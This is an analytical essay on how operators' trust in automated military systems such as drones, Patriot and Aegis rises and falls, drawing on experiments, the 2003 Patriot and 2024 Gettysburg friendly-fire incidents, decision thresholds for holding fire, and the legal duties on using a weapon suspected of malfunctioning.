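If an operator supervises four drones and one fails, she has to decide how much to keep trusting the other three. Psychologists call her trust component-specific if she judges each drone on its own record, and system-wide if one drone's failure lowers her trust in the rest.

Early experiments found system-wide trust, in which operators treat separate automated aids as one unit. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe an early experiment in which participants flew a simulated drone while automated aids monitored two gauges. Errors by one aid reduced trust in the other, which was reliable. Because the faulty aid made up half of that system, later researchers added more aids. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance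 Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges and gave participants information and feedback about each aid. Performance improved, but participants still largely treated the aids as one unit. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, seven of them monitored by perfect aids. The remaining aid, which was 70% reliable, still reduced both compliance with the others and reliance on them. They also found that false alarms spread more distrust than misses did.

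Passengers reacted in much the same way to imaginary failures. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to picture a flight. For some of them, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. These people gave lower trust ratings to the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens, and in most cases the difference was nearly as large as for the masks. Rice and colleagues found the effect again among 94 Americans, and among another 120 who imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. Of the dozen or so personal characteristics they tested, including age, education and experience with automation, only how bad people feel when automated devices fail predicted how far distrust spread. It explained about a fifth of the variation.

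Mehta and Rice's *System Wide Trust* surveyed 392 people in the United States and India and found that the distrust extended even to the pilots, the cabin crew, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Emotion accounted for part of the effect.

Winter and colleagues call this spread of distrust partly illogical, but that seems a little harsh on the passengers, who knew almost nothing else about the aircraft. Masks that fall without cause may be a sign of poor maintenance, which could affect the landing gear too. Participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to generalize their distrust, because they could watch the other aids perform.

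Experienced pilots may react differently. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues had 13 serving and retired fighter pilots supervise four drones in an immersive cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that one drone made an error in four of the six scenarios. The pilots had to report the error and, at the end, pick a drone to strike a ground target. They trusted the faulty drone less, but the researchers found no significant loss of trust in the other three. The faulty drone also took more mental effort to supervise.

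This is the best evidence against system-wide trust in a military setting, but it has limits. The fault was mild. The drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, which sets out the design. A drone that turned towards friendly troops might have shaken the pilots' trust in all four. The sample was also small. A simple before-and-after comparison of 13 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, a big effect by the standards of psychology. The study was more sensitive than that because it collected 24 drone observations from each pilot, but it could still have missed a modest spread of distrust. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study with different people and in different settings.

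Results from robot swarms look more like those from the students. In an online experiment reported in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), varying shares of a simulated swarm broke down. The more robots failed, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), did not find this effect. In that experiment, 23 people steered a swarm of 256 simulated robots, of which between 5% and 50% failed after a minute. Average willingness to rely on the swarm was 3.60 out of 5 with the fewest failures and 3.22 with the most, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

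Capiola and colleagues interpret their result as system-wide trust, but robots in a swarm, unlike gauges in a row, steer by their neighbours, so a broken one can lead working ones astray. Participants also rated the whole swarm, not just its healthy robots. A swarm that has lost half its robots has fewer to spare if more fail, so it makes sense to rely on it less, even if it has found plenty of targets so far.

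Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between the fighter pilots and the students, but no study has isolated its effect. The pilots also supervised aircraft they could tell apart, faced a different kind of fault and had a more realistic task. An experiment that gave students and pilots the same drones and faults would help separate these explanations.

### When distrust should spread

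Mator and Piper treat component-specific trust as the ideal because one component's performance shouldn't bias an operator's view of unrelated ones. But drones of the same model are related, because they may share a software flaw. A loose compass in one drone gives an operator no reason to trust the others less, unless the same technician fitted all the compasses. Drones can also share a route file, a batch of parts or a false satellite signal.

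How far distrust should spread therefore depends on how likely it is that the cause is shared. Let *s* be the chance that a drone swerved because of software that the unit's other drones also run. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the others has a 30% chance of swerving on its next mission if the cause is shared and a 1% chance if it isn't. The chance that any one of them swerves is then:

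0.30*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)

If maintainers have found a loose compass and put *s* at only 5%, the chance is about 2.5%. If the trouble began just after a software update and *s* is 80%, the chance is about 24%. If a swerve counts as the fault in the earlier harm calculation, 24% is well above the 10% threshold for stopping in quiet conditions but below the 50% threshold that applied when missiles were incoming. An operator who rightly distrusts a whole group of drones can therefore still be right to use them in an emergency.

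The other drones' behaviour is also evidence of whether the cause is shared. Suppose the crew starts with no idea, so *s* is 50% and the chance of another swerve is 15.5%. Three drones with the same software then fly the same mission without trouble. This would happen about 34% of the time if the software were at fault (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and 97% of the time if it weren't, so *s* falls to about 26% and the chance of a swerve on a later mission falls to 8.6%. The crew can now reasonably use the drones again even in quiet conditions. But if the mistake appears only over snow and those three drones flew over grass, the crew learns almost nothing from their flights.

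By this standard, the students with eight gauges were wrong to let distrust spread, because the other aids were independent and reliable. The fighter pilots' judgement is harder to assess. The researchers used names and hints about capabilities to make the four drones seem to be all one type in some scenarios and two each of two types in others. This made no difference to the pilots' trust. They were right that the other drones were sound, but a careful pilot who knew only that one drone had failed should have doubted another of the same type slightly more than one of a different type. Lyons suggested that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

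The cause of failures should matter as well as their number. Hamdan and colleagues suggest that people might react very differently to a swarm with robots damaged by terrain than to one with algorithms corrupted by an enemy. Their experiment couldn't compare the two because participants were told only that the swarm would run into unexpected countermeasures.

### What serving operators report

Operators in the field rarely know how reliable their equipment really is, and they judge it from limited experience. Navickienė (2026), in *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, interviewed six people who had flown drones for the Lithuanian armed forces. They mostly trusted their drones, but their trust fell most in unexpected and critical situations, and some lost trust when equipment did not perform as its manufacturer had claimed.

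Operators use the manufacturer's figures to decide how much to trust a drone initially. Some of the six operators also considered it very important to know who had made the drone. Suppose a brochure lists a control range of 10 kilometres, but the video freezes at 6. The drone may be working properly if the manufacturer measured the range over open ground and the operator is flying among hills. The operator should stop relying on the 10-kilometre figure, and perhaps on the brochure's other figures, but needn't conclude that the drone is broken.

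The weather, the flight distance, and the stability of the radio link and video also affected the operators' trust. They were reassured to know that a drone had a built-in procedure for returning if it lost contact.

The operators wanted long practice on one system and commanders who tolerate mistakes. According to Navickienė, tolerance builds trust and helps missions succeed. It could also affect what commanders hear about failures, because an operator who expects blame for a lost drone has a reason not to mention that it behaved oddly before the loss. Six interviews can't show how common these views are. Navickienė found some of the six operators through recommendations, so they may have had similar outlooks, and she does not generalise from them to all drone operators.

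Surveys reach more people, but they usually ask about imagined uses rather than failures the respondents have experienced. *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that American troops' willingness to work with intelligent machines depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations together. It also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when ground forces were under fire, though others disputed that finding. If it is right, some troops become less willing to depend on a drone as the danger rises, before anything has gone wrong with it.

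### Stated trust and actual behaviour

People's stated trust in a machine is a weak guide to how they will use it. In the swarm experiment by Hamdan and colleagues, participants could change the swarm's direction once after some of its robots had failed, and the researchers treated a quick intervention as a sign of lost trust. The correlation between participants' stated willingness to rely on the swarm and how long they waited to intervene was only −0.10, close to zero. In the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues, two groups reported similar losses of trust but behaved in opposite ways, so trust ratings alone would not have shown which group was slow to act on alerts. Rice and colleagues give a similar warning about their own study, in which passengers never had to act on their answers.

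Some recent military experiments have measured decisions directly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task in May 2025. The cadets made an initial identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of members of the public of similar age and education. Military training may be the reason, but people who choose West Point also differ from other people in many ways, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

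A much larger experiment found that soldiers trusted an algorithm too little. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. The researchers set out to learn whether soldiers would follow the aid too readily, but found algorithm aversion: soldiers rejected its advice more than its quality warranted, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. The cadets' results are compatible with this, because identifying a target differs from approving a strike that may kill civilians. A soldier can believe an identification and still refuse the strike on moral grounds, and researchers who record only the refusal may mistake it for distrust.

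Soldiers may also behave differently in a real war. A comment on Schneier's post quotes a passage from the paper that cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that recommends suspected militants as targets. Operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. If it was right, wartime pressure led operators to do the opposite of what the soldiers did in the experiment.

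The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is just as hard to classify. Puscas faults the controllers for failing to challenge Aegis's identification, but Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Because the accounts contradict each other on what Aegis reported, the case is poor evidence for either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

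People may also ignore a machine altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment that recorded participants' moral decisions in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people sometimes give an AI aid's data no weight, although most researchers assume they give it at least some. A commander therefore can't assume that an aid on a crew's screen influenced the crew's decision.

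Practising drone operators sometimes refuse automation that works well. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) reports that some operators of the US Army's Shadow drone reject a highly reliable automatic landing feature and land by hand, even though this involves a complex checklist and a greater risk of error. Operators who land by hand don't see the automatic landing succeed, so they get no new evidence that might change their minds.

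Wilson and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a target-detection aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. Trust did not differ clearly between the two groups, although the researchers had expected it to. The operators had to verify every alert themselves, so the aid's errors may have had too little consequence to affect their trust. Fatigue did seem to affect it, as the most tired operators trusted the accurate aid most and distrusted the inaccurate one most. But the study covered two levels of accuracy and three levels of fatigue, with fewer than four operators on average in each combination, so this is only weak evidence that tired crews react more strongly to a machine's mistakes.

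## Accepting, overriding or holding fire during an engagement

An air-defence operator who doubts the system's identification of a target may have a minute or less to act. She can accept the identification, seek confirmation, switch to a less automatic mode, hold fire or shut the system down. Every option except the first reduces the chance of a wrong shot but gives a real attacker more time or a clearer path.

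The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

| Option | What a Patriot crew does | Cost in time | Cost in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Authorises the shot, or lets automatic mode fire | None | None against a real attack, but nothing prevents a mistaken shot |
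| Seek confirmation | Queries the aircraft's transponder, checks its track history, asks headquarters | Seconds to a minute or more | Small against a slow aircraft, possibly total against a ballistic missile |
| Use a less automatic mode | Requires a person's consent to every shot | A few seconds per target | Small against one target, large against a mass attack |
| Hold fire | Blocks launches at one target | Almost none | The target gets through if it is hostile |
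| Shut down | Takes the launchers or radar out of action | However long a restart takes | Everything the battery was covering |

An operator may still be able to correct a mistake after launch. According to the news agency UPI (2003), Patriot's "engage hold" command blocks automatic launches at a target, while "hold fire" also orders any missile already flying towards it to self-destruct.

Briefly holding fire on a suspected enemy aircraft can add little risk. UPI describes a simulation from the 1990s in which friendly aircraft within Patriot's range strayed from their expected routes for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off those routes for at least 90. Crews that waited 60 seconds before firing would have cut the likelihood of shooting down a friendly aircraft by 86% without letting any more hostile ones through. However, a ballistic missile might land within those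 60 seconds, and an enemy who learned of the delay could follow the friendly routes for longer.

Commanders limit a crew's options in advance by setting a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a specific order. Patriots were reportedly on weapons hold in the 1991 Gulf War and fired on no allied aircraft. But even weapons hold would have allowed the first Patriot shoot-down of 2003, because the crew believed it was defending itself.

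### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The Army had known for years that Patriot could misidentify targets. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, organisers jammed radios and identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder signals. When friendly jets strayed into missile zones, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6%. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes later operational tests in which the system misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, also criticises training built on rote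 drills and a culture of trusting the system without question.

Patriot's automatic mode was a particular worry. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but grew more confident in it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

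At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew near the jet's route was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the full air picture. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the crew. The descending jet met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered models from all over the world.

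The jet did not answer an IFF query. Its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF check, which the board thought made the accident more likely. The battery's crew fired and killed both men aboard the jet. US investigators concluded that the battery's crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

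Patriot's computer uses the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying something as a missile, so the missing reply could not independently confirm the label on the screen. A view of the wider air picture would have provided independent evidence. So would a short delay, because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. It is uncertain how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

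After the loss, a British commander assured his aircrews that the Americans had changed Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. The incident is weak evidence that pilots had lost confidence in Patriot, because the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi, as Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. *Machine Failing*, a study of software's part in military accidents, provides better evidence, reporting that pilots feared airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, also wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

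Commanders had also put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley's 2017 account, there was no missile, and radar interference had produced the track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile but hit White's jet instead, killing him.

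The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from U.S. Central Command, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The accounts disagree on whether the officer meant to fire, but they may be easier to reconcile on what the radars detected. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. If that happened here, each battery was helping to cause the other's mistake, so their reports did not confirm each other.

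Coyle asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off during the war. But a ban on firing at aircraft would not have prevented either loss, because both crews believed they were firing at missiles.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, forbade crews to shoot without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley says the order in effect left Patriot unable to do its job. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later changed its training and added a mode called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The mode requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement, so making a launcher ready can no longer set off a shot by accident.

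### The Vincennes and an altitude reading

Before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its crew misunderstood the altitude data and reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The airliner was climbing, and the Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied the correct altitude.

*Machine Failing* gives several possible reasons. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. They had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s but did not get one. The crew may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude.

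Another possibility is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received an accurate reading for the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

Any of these explanations would make the Vincennes a poor reason to teach crews to distrust their machines. Its crew needed to read the altitude correctly and believe it, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which needed to doubt the label on its screen. Accurate altitude data do not settle the separate dispute over whether Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian.

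### What the Gettysburg's crew knew

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

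Some of the Gettysburg's crew knew that its IFF equipment had been failing repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, in which several watchstanders (sailors who operate the ship's consoles) described frequent faults, including out-of-date IFF displays. Those on duty when the ship fired, however, did not know that IFF wasn't working, partly because of a shift change. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators, unaware of the malfunction, took over while the jets were returning. The crew had also not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

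Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network had performed poorly for weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators blamed the shooting partly on "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also thought every friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

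In this case the crew relied too much on the lack of an IFF reply, which suggests an aircraft is probably not friendly when IFF is working but means very little when it is broken. The Navy later found IFF software problems on other types of ship too, so the crews of those ships would have been right to distrust their own equipment.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that, despite the faults, watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the Gettysburg from firing on the jets, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only a very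 quick order could have prevented the second. The rest of the delay mattered because the ship was also tracking a third Super Hornet, though it did not fire at it.

Other circumstances made the jets harder to recognise. The crew had limited the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted sailors for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor training, backup and cohesion but omits the IFF faults, which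 understates the role of equipment in the shooting.

### A veto in name only

Hawley attributes the Patriot shoot-downs largely to automation bias, but he does not put most of the blame on the crews, who had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Experiments suggest that automation bias also depends on people's background. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected people's choices.

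The participants were members of the public in no danger, so the exact pattern may not carry over to missile crews. If it does, a brief introduction to an AI system could leave a crew more likely to over-trust it than no introduction would. The West Point cadets' better-calibrated trust and the Israeli soldiers' reluctance to accept good advice also suggest that automation bias is not a fixed human trait.

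Armed forces often answer concerns about automated weapons by pointing out that a person can veto a shot. Hawley replies that this requirement, which US policy calls "positive human control", has never had a clear definition. In his experience, developers and users say they have met it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

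A veto is of little use unless the operator has time to use it, training in when to use it, and information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of all three. A person decided to fire, but the result was probably the same as it would have been in automatic mode.

Even well-trained operators may struggle to stay alert while watching a quiet screen. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Poor teamwork is another difficulty. If the Gettysburg investigators are right, the strike group had the time and information to prevent the shooting, but its members failed to put the information together or challenge one another.

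The main objection to encouraging vetoes is that overriding a sound system can also kill people. Hawley accepts this. In a mass missile attack, operators who insist on checking every shot may be too slow to stop missiles that the system would have hit. In 1991 a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A timing error in Patriot's software caused the failure, but a crew that wrongly held fire could produce the same result.

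### A threshold for holding fire

The earlier rule for using a suspect system also applies to a single shot, with deaths as the measure of harm. Let *p* be the chance that the target is false, meaning that it isn't the threat the system says it is. Let *W* be the number of deaths from a wrong shot and *L* the expected number of deaths if the crew ignores a real threat. Firing costs *pW* expected deaths and holding fire costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so holding fire costs fewer lives when *p* is above:

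*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *W*)

This assumes that a shot always stops a real threat and always kills everybody aboard a false one.

| Expected deaths from ignoring a real threat | Threshold if the false target is a two-person aircraft | Threshold if it is an airliner carrying 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (invented) | 60% | 1% |
| 28 (the toll at Dhahran) | 93% | 9% |

With 3 lives at stake, a crew that is 90% sure of a threat should fire if the only other possibility is a two-person jet, but hold fire if it is a full airliner. Even a small chance of an airliner makes a large difference. If a false target has a 5% chance of being the airliner and a 95% chance of being the jet, a wrong shot kills 16.4 people on average. The highest chance of a false target at which the crew should still fire then falls from 60% to about 15%.

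The calculation also shows why the Gettysburg's crew needed to know about the IFF faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 aircraft and missiles approaching a ship are hostile and never answer an IFF query. If IFF works properly and misses only 1% of the 900 friendly aircraft, 9 will not answer. The chance that a silent contact is friendly is then 9 in 109, or about 8%. If IFF misses 30%, 270 friendly aircraft will be silent, and the chance rises to 270 in 370, or 73%. With a threshold of 60%, a crew that believes IFF is working will fire, while one that knows about the fault will hold fire.

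Seeking confirmation has a much lower threshold than holding fire for good. Suppose that a 60-second wait reveals 86% of false targets, as in the Patriot simulation, and adds an invented 0.1 expected deaths if the threat is real. For a two-person aircraft, waiting saves lives on average when:

*p* × 0.86 × 2 > (1 − *p*) × 0.1

This is true whenever *p* is above about 5.5%, so a crew should often wait for more information even when it would be wrong to let the target go. If the threat would arrive within those 60 seconds, waiting is the same as holding fire, and the 60% threshold applies again.

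A veto by an operator who can't tell good shots from bad ones can do more harm than good. Suppose that 10% of the shots a system proposes are wrong, that each wrong shot would kill 2 people and that each right one would save 3. Over 1,000 shots, the wrong ones would kill 200 people and the right ones would save 2,700. The operator's veto saves lives overall only if she is more than 13.5 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. She is unlikely to manage that if she sees only the data that misled the system. Hawley's criticism of nominal vetoes and the warning about overriding sound systems therefore both support giving the operator better independent information.

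The calculation is most useful before an engagement, when commanders can find out which routes airliners use, how often IFF is failing and how many seconds a crew can wait. It does not determine whether firing is lawful. With a threshold of 60%, a crew following it would fire at an aircraft that is 55% likely to be friendly or civilian, and it gives soldiers' and civilians' lives equal weight. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military, and to suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

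## Whether the law allows a suspect system to be used

The law of armed conflict gives attackers duties towards civilians, but none of its general rules mentions malfunction. The main treaty on how armed forces may attack is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states. It regulates what attackers may target, which weapons they may use and how carefully they must check before attacking. A crew that suspects its drone is malfunctioning has to work out from those rules whether it may fly the drone again.

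Some treaties on particular weapons address failure. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark. A 1996 protocol limits failures in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. No treaty sets a numerical limit on failures for autonomous weapons.

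### The rules that apply

| Article of the Protocol | What it requires | Does custom bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Disputed |
| 51(4) | Make no attack that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction, because nobody aimed it at a specific military target, the weapon cannot be aimed at one, or its effects cannot be limited | Yes |
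| 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and launch no attack likely to cause excessive harm | Yes |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive | Yes |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Disputed |
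| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use | Disputed |

The last column matters because the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are outside the Protocol. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, published a large study of customary law. The study included the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duties to verify targets, take precautions and call off unlawful attacks, but no duty to review weapons. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

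The United States long denied that customary law requires a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The Department of Defense moved closer to the Protocol in July 2023, when it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey's delegate accepted a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026 with several "must" paragraphs, including one on weapon reviews, but would not acknowledge that those paragraphs reflect settled customary law for states outside the Protocol.

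"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The duties cover defensive fire too, because Article 49 defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". An air-defence crew therefore has to verify its targets. These rules protect civilians and do little for the attacker's own side, so they bear directly on the Vincennes case but much less on the Patriot and Gettysburg cases.

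Articles 50 and 52 concern doubt about the target, which may or may not follow from doubt about the weapon. If a scout with binoculars has identified a tank, a fault in the drone casts no doubt on that identification, and the crew only has to ask whether the drone will hit the tank. But if the drone's camera is the only evidence that the object is a tank, and the drone's software may be misclassifying buses as tanks, the crew has to treat the object as a possible bus.

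Weapon review is of limited help when a weapon is suspected of malfunction. Reviewers usually examine a weapon before any crew receives it, and they judge it by its performance in tests. If the drone later starts choosing different targets, it no longer behaves like the weapon they approved. Article 36 applies to "a new weapon", so an update that changes how the drone selects targets may need another review, but an unexplained fault is not an update. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would leave the same gap. It calls for states to review only modifications, which do not include faults, that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

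### From suspicion to suspension

The argument for suspending a suspect weapon is that its user must be able to direct it at a lawful target and foresee its effects, and that credible suspicion of a targeting fault undermines that ability. If both premises are true, users must stop using the weapon or narrow its use until they regain that ability.

Article 51(4) comes close to stating the first premise. Article 57 supports it by requiring attackers to judge whether civilian harm will be excessive, which they can't do without some idea of what the weapon will hit.

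Every weapon fails sometimes, and nobody thinks all artillery is unlawful because some shells miss. Courts have looked at how large the error is compared with the surroundings. An error of a kilometre matters far less in an empty desert than in a city. In May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb, killing seven people. They fired from close to the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, where it could land about a kilometre off. In the 2007 Milan Martić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the rocket could not hit specific targets in the city from that range.

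The same tribunal had trouble turning this into a number. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges assumed that a shell landing more than 200 metres from any military target was not aimed at one. In 2012 the appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre figure because it had no basis in the evidence. The law therefore has no standard margin of error. The first premise holds only in a weaker form, which is that the user needs to know roughly how often and how far the weapon goes wrong.

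A suspected fault differs from an ordinary failure rate even when the average harm is the same. In an invented example, a commander plans 20 attacks and can choose between two types of drone. Long experience shows that the first type strays on 2% of flights, from causes nobody can remove. The second type has a 10% chance of carrying a software flaw that would make it stray on 20% of flights. Without the flaw, it never strays.

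Both types would stray 0.4 times on average in 20 attacks. The first has a 33% chance of straying at least once and is very unlikely to stray three or more times. The second has a 90% chance of having nothing wrong with it and a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause about four strays. The commander cannot reduce the first risk and can only count it when judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. She may be able to remove the second risk with a test flight over an empty field. If she has time for one, Article 57(2)(a) arguably requires it, because it is a feasible precaution that would spare civilians.

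The second premise is harder to defend, because suspicion comes in degrees. A pilot who sees one odd turn has less reason to doubt her drone than a pilot who has watched three drones dive at the wrong vehicles. The legal duties also depend on suspicion in different ways. The duty to verify applies to every attack, so even a modest suspicion adds something to check. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), begins when a problem "becomes apparent", which suggests more than a hunch. The article doesn't specify who has this duty, but lawyers commonly read it as covering everyone who can stop the attack, including the operator.

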